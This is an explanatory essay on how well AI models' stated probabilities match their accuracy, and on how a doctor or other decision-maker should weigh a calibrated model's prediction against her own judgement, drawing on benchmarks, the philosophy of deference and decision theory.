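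Someone who picks among four options at random and states a 25% chance of being right gets an average Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103 each. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

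A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the two best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that overall accuracy as the probability for every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Gemini's actual probabilities lowered its score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103, so the volunteer's probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right. This is only one volunteer, but the comparison shows why a very accurate model's good Brier score is weak evidence that its stated probabilities help a reader find its mistakes.

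The same stated probability can be accurate on one task and misleading on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading charts and on answering questions about financial documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its answers an average 97.9% chance of being correct, and 97.1% were. On the documents, it again stated about 98%, but only about 80% of its answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents when it received only the relevant files, but its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 77.9% when irrelevant files were mixed in. The document test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded the answers.

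In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each one before trying to solve it. For the 87 conjectures that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, the stated probabilities averaged 61.7%. The model settled nine of them (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

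| Model | Task | Average stated probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions on financial documents | about 98% | about four in five |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The probabilities stated for the conjectures were still evidence of which ones the model would settle. Of the nine it settled, four had a stated probability of at least 75%, compared with 13 of the 78 it did not settle. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, though the ratio is uncertain because there were only nine successes. A mathematician deciding where to spend computing time would do well to start with the conjectures given high probabilities, as Khaitan and colleagues suggest, but would be badly wrong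 to expect proofs for three out of four of them.

The model chose which problems to attempt, but that doesn't explain the poor result. A calibrated model should succeed on 70% of the problems it rates at 70%, even if it attempts only those it rates above 50%. Because of the selection, though, the result doesn't show how accurate the model's lower probabilities would have been.

### Right once and right every time

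In November 2026, Google researchers tested 18 newer models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an unusual formatting instruction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Getting every question in a group right four times in a row takes 16 correct answers, and the researchers calculated that the same five models would do this 86% of the time on average.

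The 86% matters to someone who relies on the model repeatedly, for example in an automated process where one error spoils the result. It does not mean that a single answer has a 14% chance of being wrong. For someone who asks one such question once, the relevant figure is the accuracy of a single answer. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors tend to fall on the same questions.

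This clustering of errors makes asking again a less useful way to check an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, was right on 97.8% of single tries. With four tries at each question, it was right at least once on 97.9% of questions and every time on 97.5%. Its four answers were therefore a mix of right and wrong on only 0.4% of questions, and all wrong on 2.1%. Wrong answers can still differ from one another, as the birthdays did, but if they match, asking again doesn't reveal the error. Repetition is more useful with a weaker model such as GPT-6 Luna, which gave a mix of right and wrong answers about a quarter of the time.

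Trying the model on a similar question doesn't help much either. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four similar questions had any errors, they were usually all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. A user could test the model on three close variants, get correct answers every time, and still get a wrong answer to the question they need answered.

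People's sense of what is easy is also a poor guide to where a model will fail. Kelly and colleagues had people answer one question from each group. They averaged 90.8% correct, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person working alone. But people did best on questions about images, where the models did worst. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

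These percentages do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. Everyday questions of the same kind are probably easier for the models. The test also provides no evidence about harder questions, such as whether a patient has a rare disease.

### Forecasts of future events

A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the answers. Questions about the future rule this out, since nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores models' forecasts on such questions and compares them with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others come from forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, where people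 trade on whether an event will happen.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still forecast more accurately than language models. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, while GPT-4.5, the best model, had 0.101. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about one year of model progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

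AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecast on market questions. But it is more than a chatbot, because it breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

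Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result on the grounds that comparing newer models with human forecasts from 2024 requires a statistical extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but its objection is sound.

A tournament by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem because people and programs forecast in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters this summer were still human. Together with ForecastBench, these results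 are good evidence that the best systems now forecast about as accurately as expert humans.

Equal accuracy does not establish that a system is calibrated, because the Brier score combines calibration with resolution. A specialised system's accuracy also isn't evidence that an ordinary chatbot is reliable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and most did worse than someone who just stated the base rate. General models have since improved, and Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they are about six months behind specialised systems. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open problem. Many decisions depend on such forecasts, because the decision-maker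 wants to know what will happen if she acts.

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench up to August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price. Someone who can look up the price therefore learns little from a forecast that nearly copies it, even if the forecast is well calibrated. Model forecasts are more useful on questions that have no market.

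### What readers take from the wording

Most people who use a chatbot never see a probability, so they judge how far to trust an answer from the way it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues had people read models' answers with the models' usual explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. These estimates had a much higher expected calibration error than the models' own confidence, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were also overconfident on those questions, but less so than the people reading their answers.

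Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information that their usual explanations left out.

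Kelly and colleagues looked for hedging, such as expressing doubt or offering an alternative, in the wrong answers on their test. They found it in 39% of the cases they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They did not count how often the models hedged in correct answers, so the likelihood ratio is unknown and we can't tell whether doubt from an Anthropic model is a useful warning.

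## Should a prediction replace a person's own judgement or be weighed with it?

Suppose a hospital's records show that a model diagnoses pneumonia more accurately than one of the hospital's doctors. The doctor examines a patient and thinks he is healthy, but the model flags him as ill. She could adopt the model's view in place of her own, or she could weigh the flag with her other evidence. Philosophers have long debated the same choice for laypeople who consult human experts.

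### The case for replacing it

On the preemption view, the expert's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. Its best-known defender, Linda Zagzebski, adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) explains that it applies when you have conscientiously judged that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out yourself. You should then stop relying on your own reasons about that question. Zagzebski accepts that a GPS system can be an authority, though she thinks that trust between people makes human authority stronger. Your reason to believe the verdict doesn't depend on its content. A review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe the opposite.

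The main argument for preemption is about track records. Raz used it for decisions about buying and selling shares, and Zagzebski applies it to beliefs. It has three premises:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than the person.
2. A person who always adopts the authority's answer is right exactly as often as the authority.
3. A person who weighs that answer against her own reasons will sometimes keep her own answer, and in those cases she is more likely to be wrong than the authority.

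So she does best if she always adopts the authority's answer.

Suppose the doctor and the model each judge whether each of 1,000 patients has pneumonia. Both are right on 750 patients and both are wrong on 50. Only the model is right on another 150, and only the doctor is right on the remaining 50. The model is therefore right 900 times and the doctor 800 times. If she always adopts the model's answer, she is also right 900 times. If she instead keeps her own answer for 40 of the 200 patients they disagree about, chosen more or less at random, she can expect to be right on 10 of them, where the model would be right on 30, so her total falls to 880.

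Most of the dispute is about whether weighing the prediction with one's own judgement reduces accuracy. It does if the doctor can't tell which disagreements she is right about. If she could pick out the 50 in which she is right, she would be right 950 times.

Zagzebski reports an objection to this argument from Arnon Keren, who himself accepts preemption. He points out that a person can also suspend judgement when she disagrees with the authority. In the example, the doctor would avoid 50 wrong answers this way but lose 150 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as a right answer is good. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so a person who follows it will do so when the authority thinks the evidence is inconclusive. This is a good reply for a model that gives calibrated probabilities, because the doctor can see from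 a probability near 50% that the case is unclear. She can't see this if the model answers only yes or no.

### The case for weighing

On the total evidence view, the authority's verdict is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) names Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger among its defenders. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) argues that preemption, where the authority's verdict replaces the person's own reasons, gives its worst results when the two already agree. If a doctor suspected pneumonia because of a cough and a fever, she would have to stop basing her diagnosis on those symptoms once she saw that the model agreed. If the hospital later found a fault in the model, she would have no support for the diagnosis until she went back to her own reasons.

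Preemption also gives her the wrong level of confidence. The doctor and the model agree about 800 of the 1,000 patients, and they are right about 750 of those, or 94%. When they disagree, the model is right 75% of the time. A doctor who ignores her own opinion will be 90% confident in the model's answer in both situations, for a Brier score of 0.090 (lower is better). If she uses 94% and 75% instead, her score is 0.084. Her answers are the same, but she may act on them differently. If she wants to be 80% sure of a diagnosis before acting on it, she should act when the model agrees with her and order another test when it doesn't.

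The track-record argument is therefore much stronger for yes-or-no answers than for probabilities. Even a less accurate opinion can help show when the better one is wrong, unless the doctor and the model read the same X-ray and make the same mistakes. In that case, a doctor who treats their agreement as further evidence counts the X-ray twice.

Bokros, whom Lange cites, takes a middle position by judging both views on accuracy alone. A person should average the authority's number with their own, weighting the authority's number by their probability that it is the better judge. They should adopt its number outright only if they are certain that it is. If a model gives 90%, a doctor would have said 30%, and she is 95% sure that the model is the better judge, she should settle on 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30%, or 87%. Complete certainty is hardly ever justified, so the total evidence view is right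 in principle. However, a layperson who consults a real expert should still defer almost completely.

This formula applies only if the person has no evidence beyond what the authority had. Even then, it can be wrong if she and the authority make different mistakes. Even if the doctor in the example is certain that the model is more accurate than she is, she should lower her confidence in its answer from 90% to 75% when she disagrees with it.

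### When to override an opaque model

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption, or letting an authority's judgement replace one's own, are stronger when the authority is an AI system whose reasoning people can't inspect. Users may assume that an accurate system has already considered whatever they know. Lackey worries that preemption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong human authorities. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt the way a struggling human expert does. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasons to follow an unexplained output gets no other reasons in their place.

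The point about hesitation is overstated, since many models give probabilities and some language models hedge, though not always when they should. The track-record argument also mostly holds for opaque models, because it depends only on a record of accuracy. Evaluators can test a model on thousands of cases, which they can rarely do with a doctor. But a doctor can't tell from a good record whether her patient is one of the cases the model gets wrong, and opacity makes that harder to find out.

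On Lange's own account, a person should defer to a system of proven superiority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

- The question is outside the domain in which developers validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

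Lange thinks that few current systems justify this default and that narrow medical imaging systems come closest. To justify it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when one of the four grounds applies.

On yes-or-no questions, a doctor who overrides the model on these grounds becomes more accurate if she is right in more than half of those cases, whatever her overall accuracy. If one of the grounds leads her to override the model for 40 patients, and she is right about 24 of them while the model would have been right about the other 16, her total rises from 900 to 908. To find out whether her overrides improve her accuracy, a hospital needs a joint record of her judgement, the model's prediction and the outcome for the same patients.

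Evidence that a model is more accurate than a doctor doesn't cover the kinds of cases it wasn't validated on, but this doesn't mean the doctor's judgement is better in those cases. If a disease is too rare to appear in the model's training data, the doctor may never have seen it either. She then has reason to doubt both the model's prediction and her own judgement, and perhaps to call a specialist.

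When a model makes recurring errors, adjusting its prediction is often better than ignoring it. In the earlier example, a doctor who discards Model C's 80% instead of reading it as 40% loses the information that these patients are four times as likely to be sick as the average patient.

The doctor can have a better reason to use her own judgement when comparable authorities disagree. Suppose a second model is also right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. Since the two models are equally accurate, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree. In those cases, the doctor does better by following her own opinion than by following either model only if she is right more than half the time.

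Evidence that the system didn't use can justify the largest departures, but Lange's condition is very easy to meet. A doctor in the room with a patient nearly always has information the model lacks. If that were enough to disregard the prediction, she would hardly ever defer and would return to about 800 correct answers. The evidence also has to be strong. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. The doctor notices a sign that, among patients with this prediction, is three times as common in the healthy as in the sick. The odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, so disease is still more likely. The sign would have to be nine times as common in the healthy to make the odds even. Lange also suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again, which is easy with a chatbot but impossible with a model that accepts only images.

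A defender of preemption can reply that none of this counts against the view. If the doctor can reliably tell that the model is wrong about a certain kind of patient, she is the better judge of those patients and the model was never an authority on them. Zagzebski treats exceptions this way. A member of a church may conclude that the church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching. But if she often reaches such conclusions, she should become less confident that the church is the better judge in general. Likewise, a doctor who overrides a model every day should doubt either that the model is the better judge or that her overrides are correct.

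The reply is consistent, but it still requires the person to weigh evidence at an earlier stage, when deciding which questions the authority is an authority on. In a standard test case, a trusted doctor one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. The patient might be 99% sure that the doctor knows more about medicine than he does, but he is even surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills, so he should conclude that something has gone wrong with the doctor. He needs his own knowledge of pills to reach that conclusion. So even someone who accepts preemption must use her total evidence to decide when to defer.

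### Believing a forecast and betting on it

Formal theories of deference state exactly how a person's probabilities should relate to an expert's. The simplest principle is Reflection, which tells you to adopt the expert's number when you learn it. For a forecast of rain, it is

P(rain | the expert gives x) = x, for every x

Reflection looks like the definition of calibration, with your own probabilities in place of observed frequencies. If you think a forecaster is calibrated and know nothing else that bears on tomorrow's weather, you should follow Reflection. You can apply it to one of an expert's probabilities at a time or to all of them together. Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that, for someone who defers on every question, these two versions differ only for one contrived kind of expert.

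Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that Reflection is too demanding, because experts can be unsure whether they deserve deference. The best-informed person in a room may be unsure that she is. If you learn that she is, you know something that she doubts, so you can't share all her opinions. A popular revision, New Reflection, tells you to adopt the opinions she would have if she learned this fact too. But Dorst and colleagues show that this allows deference to an expert who gives only a 20% probability to whichever of two possibilities is true. Anyone who knew that she always favoured the wrong possibility could work out the truth from her probabilities, but people who bet by them would lose every time.

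Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use her probabilities than your own current ones. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. For a yes-or-no question, Total Trust requires that for every number t,

P(rain | the expert gives t or more) ≥ t

P(rain | the expert gives t or less) ≤ t

If you learn only that the forecaster's probability is at least 70%, yours should be at least 70% too. The same applies to upper bounds, so if you learn only that hers is at most 30%, yours should be as well. But if you learn her exact probability, yours can differ from it.

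Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster only says 60% or 40%, and it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. When you hear 60%, you should be certain of rain, so you don't follow Reflection, which would have you adopt her 60%. But you do satisfy the conditions for Total Trust, because your 100% is above her 60% and your 0% is below her 40%.

Suppose that each day you can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The table gives your average daily profit, in cents, if you buy only when the probability of rain you use is higher than the price.

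| Price of the ticket | Using your own 50% | Using her numbers as stated | Reading 60% as certain rain and 40% as none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 cents | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 cents | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Her numbers never do worse than your 50%, and at 50 cents they do much better, so hers are the better choice if you have to pick in advance. But you can do even better by working out what her numbers mean instead of taking them at face value.

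You can also trust a forecaster who is slightly overconfident. Say that over 100 days, she forecasts a 100% chance of rain on 10 days and it rains on all of them, 75% on 50 days and it rains on 35, and 0% on 40 days and it never rains. Her 75% forecasts should have been 70%. But it rains on 45 of the 60 days when she forecasts at least 75%, which is 75% of them, so Total Trust still holds. If a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 when it rains, someone who knows only that it rains on 45% of days buys none. Someone who follows her forecasts buys 60 and makes $1.80, and someone who corrects her 75% to 70% buys 10 and makes $2.80.

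Serious overconfidence is different. Model C fails the test because only 40% of the patients to whom it gives at least 80% are sick.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you are certain her estimates are the same as yours or you expect hers to be more accurate on every proper way of scoring estimates. Expecting her to have a better Brier score is not enough, since in one of their examples a person expects this on every claim and still shouldn't hand over every decision to the expert. A model with a better Brier score than a doctor may therefore be the wrong guide for decisions at the doctor's particular threshold.

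### Trust limited to one subject

Most experts deserve deference only on some subjects. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster you trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. To trust her about the weather, you need only prefer her numbers to your own for decisions whose results depend on the weather.

This restriction makes the 60/40 forecaster possible. If she knows her own forecasts, you can trust her about rain but not about everything, because you know more than she does about how her forecasts relate to rain. Suppose someone sells a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if she says 60% and it then stays dry. On a day when she has said 60%, she gives dry weather a 40% chance, so she would buy the ticket and lose her money. You should make this decision yourself, because you know that it always rains after she says 60%.

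Dorst and colleagues show that for experts who are certain of their own expertise, Total Trust on all subjects is the same as Reflection, but the two differ when trust covers only one subject. They conjecture that if you trust an expert on a subject, the expert's numbers are always the better choice for decisions about that subject, but they had not proved this in general.

A doctor should usually place only limited trust in a diagnostic model. She may prefer the model's probability of pneumonia to her own and still judge for herself whether this patient would want treatment. She may also know from past cases that when the model gives a 60% probability, the patient has pneumonia closer to 90% of the time.

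### Why free evidence should not hurt

A person can update on the expert's number instead of adopting it or sticking with their own, and updating was the best policy in both betting examples. This holds in general because free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility, a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 and that Dorst and colleagues place at the start of a large literature.

The proof is short. For each output the model might give, the doctor can choose the action that is best in light of that output. One of her options is always the action she would have taken without the model. So by her own estimate, she does at least as well after every possible output, and therefore on average:

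Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Here, e is an output, a is an action, EU is expected utility, and each maximum is over the available actions. The two sides are equal if no output would change her decision.

By the same argument, an ideal reasoner does at least as well by weighing the model's answer with other evidence as by adopting it outright (preemption). Adopting the answer is just one way of matching actions to outputs, and a doctor who updates correctly on the output picks the best way.

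The theorem assumes that using the evidence takes no time or other resources, which is false if a doctor needs ten minutes to check a red flag while other patients are waiting. It also assumes that seeing the output changes only what the doctor believes. That fails if, for instance, a court would hold an ignored warning against her, because the warning then makes one of her options worse.

She must also know what she has learned and update on it by Bayes' rule. If a colleague forwards only the alarming outputs, she should treat each message as a selected output and silence as mildly reassuring. The theorem is about what she expects given her own probabilities, so if she is wrong about how often the model errs, she can update perfectly and still do worse than she would have without the prediction. Experiments in which extra information led people to worse decisions show that people often fail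 to meet the theorem's assumptions, not that the theorem is false.

These assumptions are also compatible with preemption as a practical rule. A doctor who gives her own impressions too much weight may judge 880 patients correctly when she could have judged 900 correctly by always adopting the model's answer. If the joint record shows that she is usually wrong when she overrides the model, and she can't tell which overrides are right, she should adopt its answers on that kind of question until she can.

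## Why can a calibrated prediction mislead someone with information of their own?

If a model is calibrated, its prediction matches how often illness occurs among all the patients who receive that prediction. But a doctor may see a symptom that the model can't, and patients with that symptom may be ill more or less often than others who receive the same prediction. She needs to know how often those patients are ill to weigh the prediction with her own evidence, and she can't learn that from calibration alone.

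### A sign the model cannot see

Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk of illness for each of 100 patients and a 60% risk for each of another 100. It is calibrated, because 80 patients in the first group and 60 in the second are ill. The doctor also looks for a bedside sign that is not in the model's data, and she finds it in 20 patients from each group.

| Model's stated probability | Ill, with the sign | Ill, without the sign |
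|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| 60% | 16 of 20 (80%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Among patients with the sign, those with the lower prediction have the higher risk. This might happen if the sign were a scar from an old chest operation. The scar could be a harmless explanation for the shadow on the X-ray that led the model to predict 80%. In a patient without the shadow, the scar could mean that the lung is prone to infection.

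Suppose the doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 50%. If she follows the model, she treats all 200 patients and is right about 140. If she ignores the model and treats only the patients without the sign, she is also right about 140. If she knows the whole table, she relies on the sign when the model gives 80%, ignores it when the model gives 60%, and is right about 152.

More likely, she knows how the sign relates to the illness in general, but not how it relates to the model's number. The sign appears in 20 of the 140 ill patients and 20 of the 60 healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3/7. Applying that ratio lowers the model's 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 63%, and its 60% to about 39%. So among patients with the sign, she treats those the model put at 80%, whose risk is really 20%, and sends home those it put at 60%, whose risk is really 80%. She is right about only 128 patients, fewer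 than if she had used the model alone or the sign alone.

She applied Bayes' rule correctly but used the wrong likelihood ratio. She needed to compare how often the sign appears in ill and healthy patients with the same stated probability. Among patients given 80%, it appears in 4 of the 80 who are ill (5%) and 16 of the 20 who are healthy (80%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/16, which lowers the odds of illness from 4:1 to 1:4, giving the correct probability of 20%.

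### Trusting higher numbers more

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a kind of decision rule that most people would find natural. The decision-maker has her own confidence, meaning the probability she would give before seeing the model's prediction. If she acts at some combination of her confidence and the model's number, she would also act if either were higher. The paper proves that there are infinitely many situations in which every such rule is worse than the best use of the two numbers, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and positive outcomes are more common when her confidence is higher.

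Half of the patients with the bedside sign are ill, as are 75% of those without it, so a doctor who knows this is 50% confident that a patient is ill when she sees the sign and 75% confident when she doesn't. Among the 40 patients with the sign, she does best by treating those with a stated probability of 60% but not those with 80%, which is the correct decision for 32 of them. If she instead trusts higher probabilities more, she can only treat all 40, none of them, or just those given 80%, and she then decides correctly for 20, 20 or 8. Across all 200 patients, she decides correctly for at most 140 this way, so she gains nothing from looking for the sign.

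A better model would not necessarily solve this problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even when the model's predicted probability equals the true frequency of the outcome given the model's inputs.

They questionably reserve the word "rational" for decision-makers who place more trust in higher numbers. A doctor who knows the table and treats at 60% but not at 80% is also rational, and by Good's theorem she can't expect to do worse by seeing the model's number. Their result matters for a doctor who doesn't know the table, because she is unlikely to think of trying such a rule.

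### Human-alignment

A model is human-aligned if these reversals don't occur. Write h for the decision-maker's confidence and b for the model's stated probability. For any two combinations where h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, alignment requires

P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′)

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if this condition holds, some rule that gives more weight to higher predictions is as good as any other rule. If the condition is violated by no more than a set tolerance, the loss is at most 2.5 times that tolerance, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A tolerance of two percentage points therefore means at most five fewer right decisions per 100. In the bedside example, the largest violation is 60 points.

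Alignment is only about order, so a model can be aligned and badly calibrated. Multicalibration is a stronger form of calibration that requires a model to be calibrated within each of several specified groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a multicalibrated model is aligned if the groups are defined by the decision-maker's own level of confidence. In the example, the doctor would enter her 50% or 75% before seeing a prediction, and the model would then give 20%, 80%, 95% or 55%, depending on her number and its own data.

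The corrected prediction already accounts for the person's confidence, so she only has to compare it with her decision threshold. But it reflects her private information only through that confidence. If two different signs both leave her at 50%, the correction treats them the same, which is one reason to consider protocols in which she and the model keep exchanging estimates. The correction also needs data for each level of confidence, and halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many cases.

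### Evidence from four tasks and a card game

To see whether alignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made in an earlier study. The participants dated paintings, looked for sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence in a positive answer before and after seeing a model's. The higher the model's confidence, the more theirs rose, or the less it fell, whatever their initial confidence.

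The city-recognition task had the best alignment, and its largest violation was about one percentage point. It was also the only task in which people with the model did better than the model alone, with an AUROC of 84.7% against 84.4%. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the four tasks differed in many other ways, and in the income task, which had the worst alignment, people with the model came within 0.1 points of the model alone.

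In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) therefore controlled the alignment in an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. The participant then saw the model's probability of red and could change the guess. For each probability the model gave, one pile had a higher proportion of red cards and another had a proportion lower by the same amount, so the model was calibrated by design.

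The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. One group saw cards biased towards the model's number. If the pile had more reds than that number implied, participants tended to see too few reds, so they were less confident of red when red was more likely. A second group saw cards biased away from the model's number, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth saw cards biased towards the model's number, but the researchers had recalibrated the model for each level of confidence, using data from 302 of the participants.

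| Cards shown | Largest alignment violation | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the model's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the model's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, model recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups with the original model, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest measured calibration error. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would have ranked the groups in the wrong order.

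When their first guess was not the pile's majority colour, participants in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to that colour than those in the worst-aligned group. When their first guess was already the majority colour, they were one or two points less likely to keep it. Recalibrating the model raised the share of best final guesses by about two points in both situations, but the evidence was strong only when the first guess had been right.

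The two-point gain is the better estimate of what realigning a model achieves, because the recalibrated group saw the same kind of cards as its comparison group and only the model's numbers differed. The groups behind the 15-point difference saw different cards, so they made different mistakes, and the model's predictions differed from people's first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, which created more chances for the model to correct those guesses.

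The theorem also explains little of the 15 points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well participants could have done with the best rule under which people trust higher numbers more, and this barely differed between the groups. The groups differed in how well they actually used the numbers.

Learning may be part of the reason. A decision-maker who distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and ten of the model's would have to learn the best decision for each of 40 combinations. If the model is aligned, she needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that this makes learning faster. They also ran learning programs on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. The programs that looked for cut-offs beat one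 that treated every combination separately, except on the income task. They tested only programs, so we don't yet know whether doctors would learn faster too.

### No safe formula for two calibrated opinions

Realigning a model takes data on the particular person who uses it. A general formula for combining calibrated probabilities, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, can't reliably replace that data. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations be right less often than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

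Take 150 cases from each of two hospitals, with a doctor and a model who each answer yes when their probability is above 50%.

| Cases | Doctor | Model | Positive at North Hospital | Positive at South Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 80 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 10 |

At North Hospital, the doctor predicts a 90% chance of a positive in 100 cases, of which 90 are positive, and a 40% chance in 50 cases, of which 20 are positive. She is calibrated, and so is the model. Each alone is right in 90 of its 100 predictions of 90% and 30 of its 50 predictions of 40%, for a total of 120. Anyone who follows the more confident prediction, meaning the one further from 50%, answers yes in all 20 disagreements and is wrong each time, so the total falls to 110. Averaging gives the same result, because the average of 90% and 40%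 is 65%, which is also a yes.

Answering no whenever the doctor and the model disagree would be right in 130 cases at North Hospital but only 110 at South Hospital, where following the more confident of the two would be right in 130. The doctor and the model are calibrated at South too, and each alone is again right in 120 cases. Both hospitals have 110 positive cases, and each pair of probabilities occurs as often at one as at the other, so nobody could tell from the predictions alone which hospital they were in. A rule that keeps the shared answer when the two agree can guarantee at least 120 correct answers at both hospitals only by always following the doctor or always following the model.

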